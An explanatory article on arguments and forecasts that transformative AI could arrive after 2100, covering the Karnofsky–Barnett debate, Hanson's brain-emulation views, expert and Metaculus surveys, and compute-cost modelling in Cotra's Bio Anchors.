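# Arguments that transformative AI will arrive after 2100

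## The claim that transformative AI may come after 2100

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Most forecasters who publish a date for TAI expect it well before 2100. Some researchers give reasons to expect it later: the price of computing power may fall more slowly than it used to, larger models may still lack abilities that TAI needs, firms may take decades to reorganise around a new technology, governments may restrain it, and war or depression may interrupt the research. The dispute is over how much delay each could cause, and whether together they could delay TAI past 2100.

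### Terms

Forecasters often define TAI by a rate of economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 built a widely discussed model of when it would arrive for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined TAI as AI that drives gross world product (the total output of the world's economies) to grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. World output doubles in about three years at 25% annual growth, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

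Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can. It may exist for a long time before its effects are transformative. If a laboratory built AGI in 2070, but courts, licensing bodies and employers took 35 years to let it do the work of lawyers, engineers and managers, transformative AI would not arrive until 2105.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated AI milestone. Cotra's Bio Anchors model estimates when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive based on when enough computing power to train it becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the model's headline figures as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median date, by which the forecast gives TAI an even chance of having arrived, is 2052. The post-2100 probability, which includes the chance that TAI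 never arrives, is a little over 20%.

An outside view forecasts from the record of similar cases, without a model of how this case works. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) takes this approach to economic history. Foraging gave way to farming and farming to industry, and each change came suddenly and left the world economy growing over a hundred times faster. If the pattern holds, another such change will come sometime in the next century, though the pattern doesn't show what machine would cause it. Trend extrapolation continues a measured curve into the future. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil writes that the obvious extrapolations of AI's economic impact give about a decade until AI can do all remote work. He expects those trends to slow, and his own median is 20 years.

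Erdil's expectation of a slowdown is close to a ceteris paribus reason, meaning a reason to expect a later date if everything else stays the same. If the cost of computing halves every 3.5 years, and a forecaster had assumed every 2.5 years, the forecast date for any milestone that depends on cheap computing moves later. To get a date, one also needs to know the original forecast, how far this reason moves it, and what other factors affect it, possibly in the opposite direction.

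The phrase "long timelines" can mislead because its meaning has changed. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Erdil's median of 2045 for the automation of remote work as a good example of a long timeline. It cites the policy researcher Helen Toner for the older usage, in which people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI within 30 years and doubted that it would come this century. Arguments for a date after 2100 belong to the older usage, since Erdil's median is 55 years earlier than that.

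### Possible, substantial, more likely than not

Three claims about TAI arriving after 2100 are easy to confuse. The first is that it is possible, which requires only a probability above zero, and Cotra's own timeline includes that. The second is that it has a substantial probability. There is no agreed threshold for "substantial", but one chance in five would count for most purposes, since few people would ignore an outcome that likely when making plans. The third and most demanding claim is that TAI after 2100 is more likely than not, meaning that the median date is after 2100 if "never" counts as after.

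The claims that transformative AI could possibly, with substantial probability, or more likely than not arrive after 2100 call for different evidence. A single coherent story about delay is enough to show possibility. Defending a substantial probability requires showing that delays of several decades are fairly likely. For the majority claim, that arrival after 2100 is more likely than not, the reasons to expect delay must outweigh all the evidence against it, including whatever the measured trends imply. Refuting the majority claim therefore may not weaken the claim of substantial probability. Much of the debate described below went wrong because one side defended a weaker claim while the other asked for proof of a stronger one.

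### Karnofsky and Barnett, March 2022

Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, emailed the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought was treating TAI as a remote possibility. Cowen posted the email on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky argued that many separate approaches point to this century, including the many ways of running Bio Anchors, expert surveys, and Metaculus, a site where members of the public submit forecasts. He added that the most naive extrapolation of economic growth also implies a new mode of growth this century. He wrote that specific arguments for "later than 2100" seemed "reasonably close to nonexistent". He could not see how anyone would put the probability of TAI this century much under one third, and he thought this conclusion did not depend much on how fast computing gets cheaper.

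Karnofsky's minimum probability of one third for transformative AI this century leaves up to two thirds for later or never, so a reader could accept it and still put the median after 2100. His remark about nonexistent arguments sounds like a rejection of the bold claim, and perhaps of the modest one too, but his minimum is compatible with both.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting who later joined the research institute Epoch AI, answered on Twitter on 9 March. He began by saying that he broadly agreed, and then called several of the supporting statements misleading. To the remark about nonexistent arguments he replied that he had made some himself, in an essay of 2021 with three reasons for long timelines:

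- **Deployment lag.** Most technologies take decades to get from their first working version to wide impact.
- **Overestimated generality.** Many AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s expected that a machine able to play chess would soon do other intellectual work as well. People may now be making the same mistake about recent progress and how far it will scale.
- **Regulation.** Governments may slow AI down, as they did nuclear power.

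Barnett deliberately left the outside view out of that essay because he thought forecasters already took it into account, and he wanted considerations they were missing. From the three reasons, he concluded that even optimistic assumptions about computing power needed a correction of a few decades, and that it was hard to see TAI arriving within 50 years. The essay therefore supports long timelines, but 50 years from 2021 is 2071, almost 30 years before the date in Karnofsky's sentence.

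Barnett also cited his critique of the hardware forecasts in Bio Anchors, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, published in February 2022. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the computing power that TAI might need over more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But she used a single guess for how fast computing gets cheaper, with the price halving every 2.5 years for 50 years, although the halving time over the previous decade had been nearer 3.5 years. Barnett gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. He argued that adding uncertainty and slowing the price decline makes the timeline both wider and later. Only the slower decline is a reason to expect a delay, because extra uncertainty about hardware also makes very early dates more probable, as one commenter pointed out.

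Even in this critique, Barnett did not argue for a median arrival date after 2100. He credited Cotra with a useful rebuttal of those who think AI is centuries away, and he has described his own view before 2020 as very roughly 10 to 100 years.

In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky answered the tweets one at a time and conceded that his wording had been unclear. He had meant that Cotra's report takes many approaches to the problem, not that no plausible use of its framework could yield a late date. But he also pointed to a conservative analysis in the report, which adopts the 3.5-year figure along with other cautious assumptions and still arrives at a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. He argued that pushing the median past 2100 requires several overly cautious assumptions at once, not just a slower hardware trend.

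Barnett and Karnofsky also had different milestones in mind. Barnett had written a Metaculus question that defines TAI by economic growth, and its median was after 2100 when he tweeted. Karnofsky had meant two other Metaculus questions, about AGI. He preferred those because growth figures might miss TAI, for instance if they leave out digital economies, if misaligned AI derails civilisation, or if people deliberately hold growth back to buy time. He added that the forecast on Barnett's question was volatile and had since fallen to just before 2100. Barnett acknowledged the weaknesses of growth as a measure but said the AGI questions had drawbacks at least as severe. The choice of milestone affects the post-2100 probability because slow adoption delays the growth milestone but not the AGI one, so one person can hold both forecasts without contradiction.

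Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors", which takes a very pure outside view of AGI, has also been read in two ways. Karnofsky cited it to show that people who expect TAI this century do not carry a very heavy burden of proof. Barnett later quoted its result, a 5 to 35% chance of AGI by 2100 with a central estimate of about 20%. Both readings are sound, since a starting probability of 20% is not hard to raise with good evidence, but without that evidence it leaves an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2100.

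Karnofsky did not change his position on the main point. He wrote that Barnett's arguments "look to be simply ceteris paribus reasons" for AI to take longer than it otherwise would, and that he saw no model or forecast that combined them with other considerations and put the median after 2100. He explained that by "close to nonexistent" he had meant that no argument of this form had both received much discussion and stress-testing and seemed reasonably strong to him or to a disinterested evaluator. He might therefore stand by his original sentence even if somebody produced such a model.

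This statement is much weaker than the one in the email. The amount of discussion an argument has received is some evidence of its quality, since strong arguments tend to attract attention, but a small field can neglect a good argument for years. The demand for a median after 2100 also introduces the bold claim, whereas Barnett had defended only the modest one.

Barnett said roughly this in his answer, posted in the comments on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. A ceteris paribus reason can be "specific", the word Karnofsky had used, and one can make a point without a finished model. Barnett thought someone could build a model from his reasons, and that it would plainly put more probability on dates after 2100, "even if the median is still" 2100 or earlier.

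A simple calculation supports Karnofsky's point. Delaying every date in Cotra's timeline by 30 years would move the median from 2052 to 2082. The probability of arrival after 2100 would become the probability that the original timeline gave to dates after 2070, which must be between about 20% (its figure for after 2100) and 50% (its figure for after 2052). The delay would therefore raise the post-2100 probability, perhaps by a good deal, but would not produce the median that Karnofsky asked for, which would require a delay of 48 years.

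Barnett also conceded that the size of the effect was uncertain, since nobody had built the model. He granted that Karnofsky had been technically correct about Bio Anchors, "by the slimmest of margins", because the conservative analysis has its median right at 2100. The label "ceteris paribus" fits what he told a critic in 2021, that his essay contributed evidence for one side and did not try to weigh both. He has since moved a long way from the essay's position. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2035 to 2040 as his median for US growth above 5% a year, though this is a far lower bar than TAI.

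Another commenter in the same thread disputed the premise that no model existed, claiming to have offered one with a reason to put the median past 2100. On this commenter's account, people who expect TAI this century treat the evidence as if it multiplied their starting odds by about six, when a factor of about two would be fairer. The comment does not give the starting odds. If we use Davidson's 20%, or odds of one to four, a factor of six gives a 60% chance by 2100, while a factor of two gives 33%, which is Karnofsky's floor and puts the median after 2100. The factor of two is the commenter's own judgement, so this does not settle the question, but it does show that the bold claim requires only a low starting point and a cautious reading of the evidence.

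### Whether brain emulations count

Karnofsky's email mentioned the economist Robin Hanson as an apparent exception. Karnofsky found Hanson's case for AI taking longer unconvincing, and said Hanson was also forecasting TAI "of a sort" this century, in the form of brain emulations. Barnett denied this, saying that Hanson had recently put AI more than a century away.

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines scanning a brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Once ems are cheap, "within perhaps a century", they would displace humans in most jobs, and the world economy might double every few weeks. Even doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year, so ems would far exceed the threshold in a definition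 of TAI based on its effect on growth.

Defining AI by how it is made gives the opposite answer. Hanson distinguishes ems from "usual AI", which researchers build without copying a brain. In *Researcher returns diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, he estimates that at past rates of progress, usual AI will need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and longer in most. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for the research project AI Impacts, reported that he thinks human-level AI is a century away, perhaps several. By this definition, Hanson is one of the few prominent forecasters with a date well after 2100.

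Both sides may have read Hanson correctly, as Karnofsky said. He explained that Hanson was contrasting AI with ems in the interview Barnett had linked, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, but that an explosively growing economy of digital minds is a TAI scenario in a wider sense. Hanson himself has used "AI" both ways. *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from a seminar at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes him describing ems as a form of artificial intelligence.

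The two forecasts are also linked. Hanson reasons that progress in usual AI keeps pace with the economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of progress amount to 20 doublings. If ems arrive halfway, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles monthly completes them in ten months. His long date for usual AI therefore assumes a world without ems, and is not his forecast for when the economy changes.

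Barnett denied that definitions were the problem, but he admitted that the interview did not support his claim and that he should not have linked to it. He instead pointed out that Hanson had "liked" one of Barnett's tweets on the subject, which is weak evidence for a date. Around the time his book was published in 2016, Hanson used the phrases "sometime in the next century" and "within perhaps a century", which could mean as late as about 2116. These phrases are consistent with a date this century but don't commit him to one, and Karnofsky's paraphrase was slightly firmer than its source.

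### Size and combination

Once the definitions were settled, one question neither man had answered was how much delay each reason would add. Barnett thought his three reasons would add a few decades. Two readers of the 2021 essay agreed that deployment lag and regulation would cause delay, but estimated it at about five years. Added to a median of 2052, three decades would cover well over half the distance to 2100, while five years would be a minor correction. Neither estimate came with a derivation, so resolving the disagreement requires evidence about how fast computing gets cheaper, how long software takes to be adopted, and how much regulators have delayed other technologies.

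The delays from separate reasons cannot simply be added together. If regulators take 15 years to approve a system while firms take the same 15 years to reorganise to use it, the total delay is 15 years, not 30. A slower hardware trend stretches the whole wait for affordable computing, so it adds more years the further off the milestone was to begin with. One reason can also weaken or strengthen another, and Karnofsky and Barnett disagreed about which happens when hardware progress slows. Karnofsky expected people to put more effort into efficient software and specialised hardware, which would recover part of the lost time. Barnett agreed that a change to the hardware forecast should change other parts of the forecast too, but he expected software progress to slow as well, because researchers test new software ideas on hardware and with less of it will find fewer that work.

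## How much probability forecasters put after 2100

Neither Karnofsky nor Barnett derived a probability for the years after 2100, but several groups of forecasters have stated one or given enough of a timeline to calculate it. These probabilities range from about 12% to about 97%. Much of that spread comes from the use of different milestones, so interpreting each figure requires knowing how the question was worded.

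### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also polls superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers both groups submitted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked them for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the expected year if that happens.

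Its definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a panel will recognize a system as AGI before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The other 20% includes AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and a system that only half the panel considers AGI.

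The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. That leaves 20% for the last 35 years of the century and 20% for later or never. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, so there may be no expert who holds exactly this timeline.

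Asking whether a panel will say that AGI exists is also different from asking whether it will exist. Someone who is sure that AGI will exist by 2090 but expects experts to go on arguing about it should answer the AGI question with less than 100%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier LEAP question on similar grounds. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, and then treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. It corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

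Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, under a looser definition than the institute's, and only 3.9% thought it impossible. If 3.9% is roughly typical, "never" makes up a small part of the panel's 20%.

AGI dates are also an imperfect guide to TAI dates, and TAI could come before AGI. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. Experts gave an average chance of 24% that AI will rank with agriculture and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Their median forecast gives only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a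 median. But some experts may well expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, in which case 20% is too high an estimate of the chance that an impact of that size comes after 2100.

### Questions about economic growth

Forecasts change when the milestone is a rate of growth, as in the Metaculus question *Transformative AI Date* (will_aldred and Barnett, 2023). In November 2025, the median forecast was November 2039, and forecasters gave 11.7% probability to dates after 2100. By February 2026, the question had 169 forecasters and a median of May 2040.

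A related Metaculus question asks for the first year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by 30%, the top of Cotra's range for TAI. In the February 2026 copy of will_aldred and Barnett's page, the median for that question was October 2059, nearly 20 years later than for the TAI question. The forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates after 2134, so they must have given more than 25% to dates after 2100, over twice the figure for the TAI question, which doesn't specify growth. Only 114 people had answered, and the median had been January 2052 three months earlier, so the exact dates deserve little trust, though the large gap between the two questions is harder to dismiss.

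Other forecasts on the site make the gap look odd at first. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system around the start of the 2030s. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* had a median of about four years between AGI and world GDP 25% above any earlier year's, with a range from two years before AGI to 15 years after it. Adding four years to the AGI date puts explosive growth in the mid-2030s, more than 20 years before the date on the GDP question.

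A third forecast helps to explain the difference. In January 2025, 166 forecasters on the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* gave a 60% chance that world GDP will grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. That leaves a 40% chance of no such growth in those 15 years. Forecasters may leave out this possibility when they estimate the wait between AGI and rapid growth, but they have to include it when they forecast the date of rapid growth.

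Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put much more probability after 2100. A group of 34 gave a 2.75% chance that world GDP will exceed its previous peak by 15% in some year before 2100. That leaves about 97% for later or never, even though 15% growth is below Cotra's threshold. This supports the majority claim far more strongly than any survey about AGI. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2060, with an interval reaching to 2120, so the growth forecast implies that most of them expected decades of AGI without explosive growth.

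The 2.75% estimate is four years old and probably out of date. The few specialists who answered the same question disagreed with it, and five of them gave 25%. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts on the LEAP panel did, though we don't know what they would now say about 15% growth.

### Every task or every occupation

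Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues about two milestones that sound almost the same. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

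Both milestones concern what is feasible, whether or not any employer has adopted it. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. Researchers have nevertheless put it at least half a century later in all four surveys that asked about both:

| Year of answers | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap |
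|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from Katja Grace's *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reported medians of 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs. The last comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. It also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

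Karnofsky complained in March 2022 that he had seen no forecast with a median after 2100. The occupations column shows that AI researchers had already given one, if full automation of labour counts as the milestone. Their median was still after 2100 in the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has since fallen to 2098, which leaves almost 50% probability for dates after 2100. But the researchers gave no model to support this forecast, and the same population put the task milestone, which is logically stronger, decades earlier. Anyone who cites 2116 or 2098 as expert opinion has to explain why the occupation question deserves more trust than the task question.

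Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and combined the two questions, which gave a median of 2073. Combining them is a reasonable response to an unexplained contradiction, but the compromise may match few people's actual views. His curve for HLMI alone does not reach 80% until 2110, so it puts a little over 20% after 2100, close to the figures from the LEAP panel and Bio Anchors.

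These tails depend partly on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski describes how analysts then fit a continuous curve to each researcher's answers and combine the curves. When a researcher's three answers all concern dates before 2100, the probability after 2100 depends on the shape of the curve that the analyst chose.

Smaller changes in wording affect forecasts too. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that in the 2022 survey, the first group's combined median was 29 years away and the second group's was 46. This 17-year difference is about as large as the whole change in the median HLMI forecast between 2016 and 2024.

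People also change their answers for no clear reason. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, resurveyed some of the researchers from 2016 and found that their combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076. The follow-up group was so small that the shift was not statistically significant.

Even so, the medians for both milestones have moved earlier in each survey since 2022, and the researchers who answered the latest one, almost two years ago, had not yet seen the systems of 2025 and 2026. A new survey would probably give earlier dates again, but researchers have no track record of dating AGI successfully, so it is hard to know how much weight their revisions deserve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the same point about expert surveys in general and adds that they may attract researchers who are optimistic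 about their field.

### The reasons behind the numbers

Few named forecasters defend a date a century or more away. The clearest example is Hanson, who estimates that AI other than brain emulations will take two to four centuries. He has since added an argument based on falling population. Recent surveys are evidence against his assumption that progress will continue at its past rate. AI researchers now expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 19 years sooner than they did in 2016, though the two surveys were only eight years apart.

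A combined probability does not show how many people share Hanson's view. The average probability for dates after 2100 is 20% if every researcher gives 20%, but also if one researcher in five is certain of a later date and the rest rule it out. Almost everyone accepts a long delay as a real possibility in the first case, while in the second only a committed minority does, and one could examine their arguments. The LEAP result is somewhat more informative, since a median of 80% means that at least half of the experts leave 20% or more for later or never.

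Even a full set of individual answers would not show why forecasters put probability after 2100. The LEAP panel answered a question about what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but an obstacle that prevents AGI by 2040 could be overcome well before 2100. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but some of them may expect that breakthrough soon.

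Adjusting a forecast for a particular cause of delay may count that cause twice. For example, moving every date in the LEAP timeline 35 years later to account for regulation, war and slower hardware would double its post-2100 probability, from 20% to 40%. But the panelists could already have considered those causes when they answered, and readers can't tell from the published medians whether they did.

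The HLMI question is easier to adjust because its wording excludes two causes of delay. *AI Impacts Survey*, by thezvi, quotes the instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A forecaster who starts from the HLMI median of 2042 and wants a date for TAI in the economic sense has to add the time firms need to adopt the technology and allow for the chance that a war or a depression interrupts the research. The wording doesn't exclude slower hardware progress, so the researchers may already have included it in their dates.

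## Slower growth in computing power

In Cotra's Bio Anchors model, the assumed slowdown in hardware progress is a number in a spreadsheet, so anyone can change it and see how much the forecast date of TAI changes. Survey answers don't show how much a researcher allowed for slower hardware.

### How Bio Anchors turns computing power into dates

Cotra first asked how many computing operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows, so she made six estimates, each tied to a biological quantity. Barnett summarises them in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. One, the lifetime anchor, uses the computation a human brain performs during childhood. Another, the evolution anchor, uses the computation performed over the course of evolution from the first organisms with neurons to humans.

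Three neural-network anchors are based on the brain's computing speed, which is used to estimate the size of a comparable model and then the amount of data a model of that size needs. They differ in how much computation the model must do to learn from one data point. This amount is much smaller for predicting the next word in a text than for a task whose outcome appears only after a long effort. The genome anchor bases the model's size on the amount of information in the human genome and assumes tasks with such delayed outcomes.

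Cotra weighted the six estimates and combined them into one distribution, with non-negligible probability all the way from 10^24 to 10^50 operations. She then forecast three quantities: how many operations a dollar buys, how far better algorithms reduce the operations needed, and how much anyone will pay for one training run. A given requirement becomes affordable in the first year in which

spending × operations per dollar × software gain since 2020 ≥ training requirement.

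If the requirement is 10^32 operations and better algorithms have cut it a thousandfold, the run needs 10^29 operations, which cost $1 billion at 10^20 operations per dollar. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution of possible requirements that is affordable by then.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the numbers Cotra used. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and that the operations needed halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and reaches about $100 billion by 2040. It is capped at 1% of the output of the largest national economy, a limit Cotra took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Once spending reaches that cap, it grows with the economy at 3% a year.

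The result is the probability that somebody could afford to train TAI, not the probability that TAI exists. Cotra, quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, expected the model's probability to be too high for years like 2025, when missing data, testing or regulation could still hold TAI back. She expected it to be too low for years like 2075, because researchers would probably have found another route to TAI by then. On her view, then, the roughly 20% probability that the model leaves for dates after 2100 is too high.

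Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, treats Cotra's model as a rough limit on how late TAI is likely to arrive. On its main forecasts, a training run in 2100 could repeat all the computation that every animal in history has performed. He puts the chance of TAI by then at two in three. One reason he goes no higher is that some tasks may prove impossible to learn by trial and error, however much computing power is available.

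### How fast computing gets cheaper

Karnofsky's picture of abundant computing power depends on the price forecast, which Barnett disputed. He objected that all three of Cotra's forecasts are point estimates, so the final curve doesn't reflect uncertainty about price, software or spending. He took his slower estimate, that the price halves every 3.5 years, from an analysis by Median Group. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors need proportionately less power, which had let engineers speed up each generation of chips without overheating them.

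Cotra knew about the slow decade and chose 2.5 years as a compromise. She thought the recent trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, and Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 was a large advance on its predecessor. Barnett found these reasons for optimism weak. He did not see why engineers would suddenly find a technology that restored the old pace.

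Computing becomes about a million times cheaper when its price halves 20 times, which takes 50 years at Cotra's rate and 70 years at Barnett's. If progress depended only on cheaper hardware, a milestone that required this drop would arrive 20 years later at Barnett's rate. Better software and higher spending also contribute, which shortens the delay. If the number of operations needed halves every three years and spending grows by 3% a year, a milestone that is 50 years away at Cotra's rate is just under 59 years away at Barnett's.

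Even that may be too much, because neither rate measures the price of large AI training runs specifically. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic could bring that price down faster for perhaps ten years. Cotra had expected such gains. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80% of the cost of a graphics chip, and she thought designs with more local memory could cut the total cost by a factor of three, and 8-bit arithmetic by another factor of two. This one-time sixfold saving would equal nine years of price decline at Barnett's rate.

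Cotra's initial estimate of the price of computing was also too high. In 2022 she noted that the A100 was two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, that large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and that they used about half of a chip's capacity rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections make computing at least six times cheaper than she first estimated. That year she moved her median estimate for the arrival of TAI earlier, to 2040.

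Karnofsky replied on Cold Takes that Barnett had not said what his slower rate would do to the final forecast. Cotra's conservative analysis combines that rate with a cap on price-performance, four orders of magnitude above the hardware of the time, and Karnofsky thought the cap mattered more. At 3.5 years per halving, hardware reaches the cap after about 47 years, in the late 2060s, and then stops improving. The analysis still gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2100, and of its six anchors, only the evolution anchor gives less. Barnett had already pointed out in his critique that on these assumptions nobody comes close to affording a rerun of evolution this century, but the other five anchors don't require this.

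Hadshar's rerun of the model supports a late date more strongly. She replaced Cotra's inputs with the median answers of superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They expected the price of computing power to halve every 4.1 years. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, and their answers implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about software, expecting the computing power needed for a given task to halve every 1.6 years, though that answer concerned only image recognition up to 2030. With these inputs, the model gives a 60% chance of TAI by 2100 and a median of about 2090. With the most cautious answers to all three questions, it gives a 31% chance by 2100, so the median falls after the end of the century.

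Karnofsky said he had never seen a model produce a median after 2100. Here one does, but only at the pessimistic edge of a range, and the forecast of slow growth in spending contributed most to that result. That forecast soon proved too low, since by 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Operations per dollar were also outside their 90% interval for 2024, and Cotra's more optimistic figure was certain to prove more accurate. Hardware also doesn't explain most of the superforecasters' scepticism. Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 with their inputs, but they gave it a 3.75% chance, using a threshold of 15% growth.

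Barnett later helped develop the framework behind Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, which estimates the training requirement from the measured performance of neural networks instead of from biology. Users can change the model's figures for investment, price-performance, software progress and the training requirement if they doubt them.

### The same sum from 2026

This estimate assumes that the largest training run today uses 5 × 10^26 operations, that price-performance doubles every 3.5 years, and that spending grows by only 3% a year, as if it had already reached its ceiling. The first figure is uncertain because laboratories have disclosed little about their training runs since 2024. In the 74 years to 2100, price-performance doubles about 21 times, a factor of 2.3 million, and spending rises about ninefold. The largest affordable run in 2100 is then about 10^34 operations,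 20 million times today's. With Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time, it would be about 4 × 10^36.

Cotra's model gives a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. The inputs that Hadshar lists imply that a training run equivalent to roughly 10^35 operations with 2020 software would be affordable that year, so the median requirement in Cotra's distribution must be near 10^35. A run of 10^34 operations falls one order of magnitude short of the median before any gain from software, but software has already improved more than tenfold on at least one measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

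The cap on hardware makes a bigger difference than the halving time. A cap four orders of magnitude above the hardware of 2020 leaves room for about a 3,000-fold improvement after 2026. The largest run in 2100 would then use only about 10^31 operations, so better software would have to reduce the operations needed by a factor of roughly 7,000. Halving them every six years would be enough.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the present halving time, which range from six to eight months. For the median to fall after 2100, then, hardware progress would have to slow and later stop, and software progress would also have to drop to about a ninth of its present rate and stay there. This calculation ignores any software progress since 2020.

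Holding spending growth to 3% from now on is also a severe assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A laboratory in that position could make its largest training run several times bigger without buying more chips.

### Limits on spending, factories and power

Growth in spending will nevertheless have to slow fairly soon. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Six more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $160 trillion a year, nearly twice the output of the world economy in 2020. AI could postpone the slowdown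 for long only by enlarging the economy itself. Some of the superforecasters raised this possibility, and Cunningham and colleagues model it as a loop in which better AI raises output and higher output pays for more chips.

The rising cost of chip factories could also slow the fall in prices. In the comments on Barnett's post, a reader who works in a related industry brought up Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a leading-edge factory doubles about every four years. The world economy takes about 25 years to double. In 2020, world output was about $85 trillion, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened a factory that cost $17 billion. If both trends continue, a single factory will cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080.

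Economic limits would end the trend long before that, since a factory would already cost 1% of world output in about 2047. These dates depend heavily on the growth rate. The commenter also cited a McKinsey estimate that costs rose by 13% a year between 2001 and 2014. At that rate, a factory would cost 1% of world output in about 2060, and the crossover would come after 2100.

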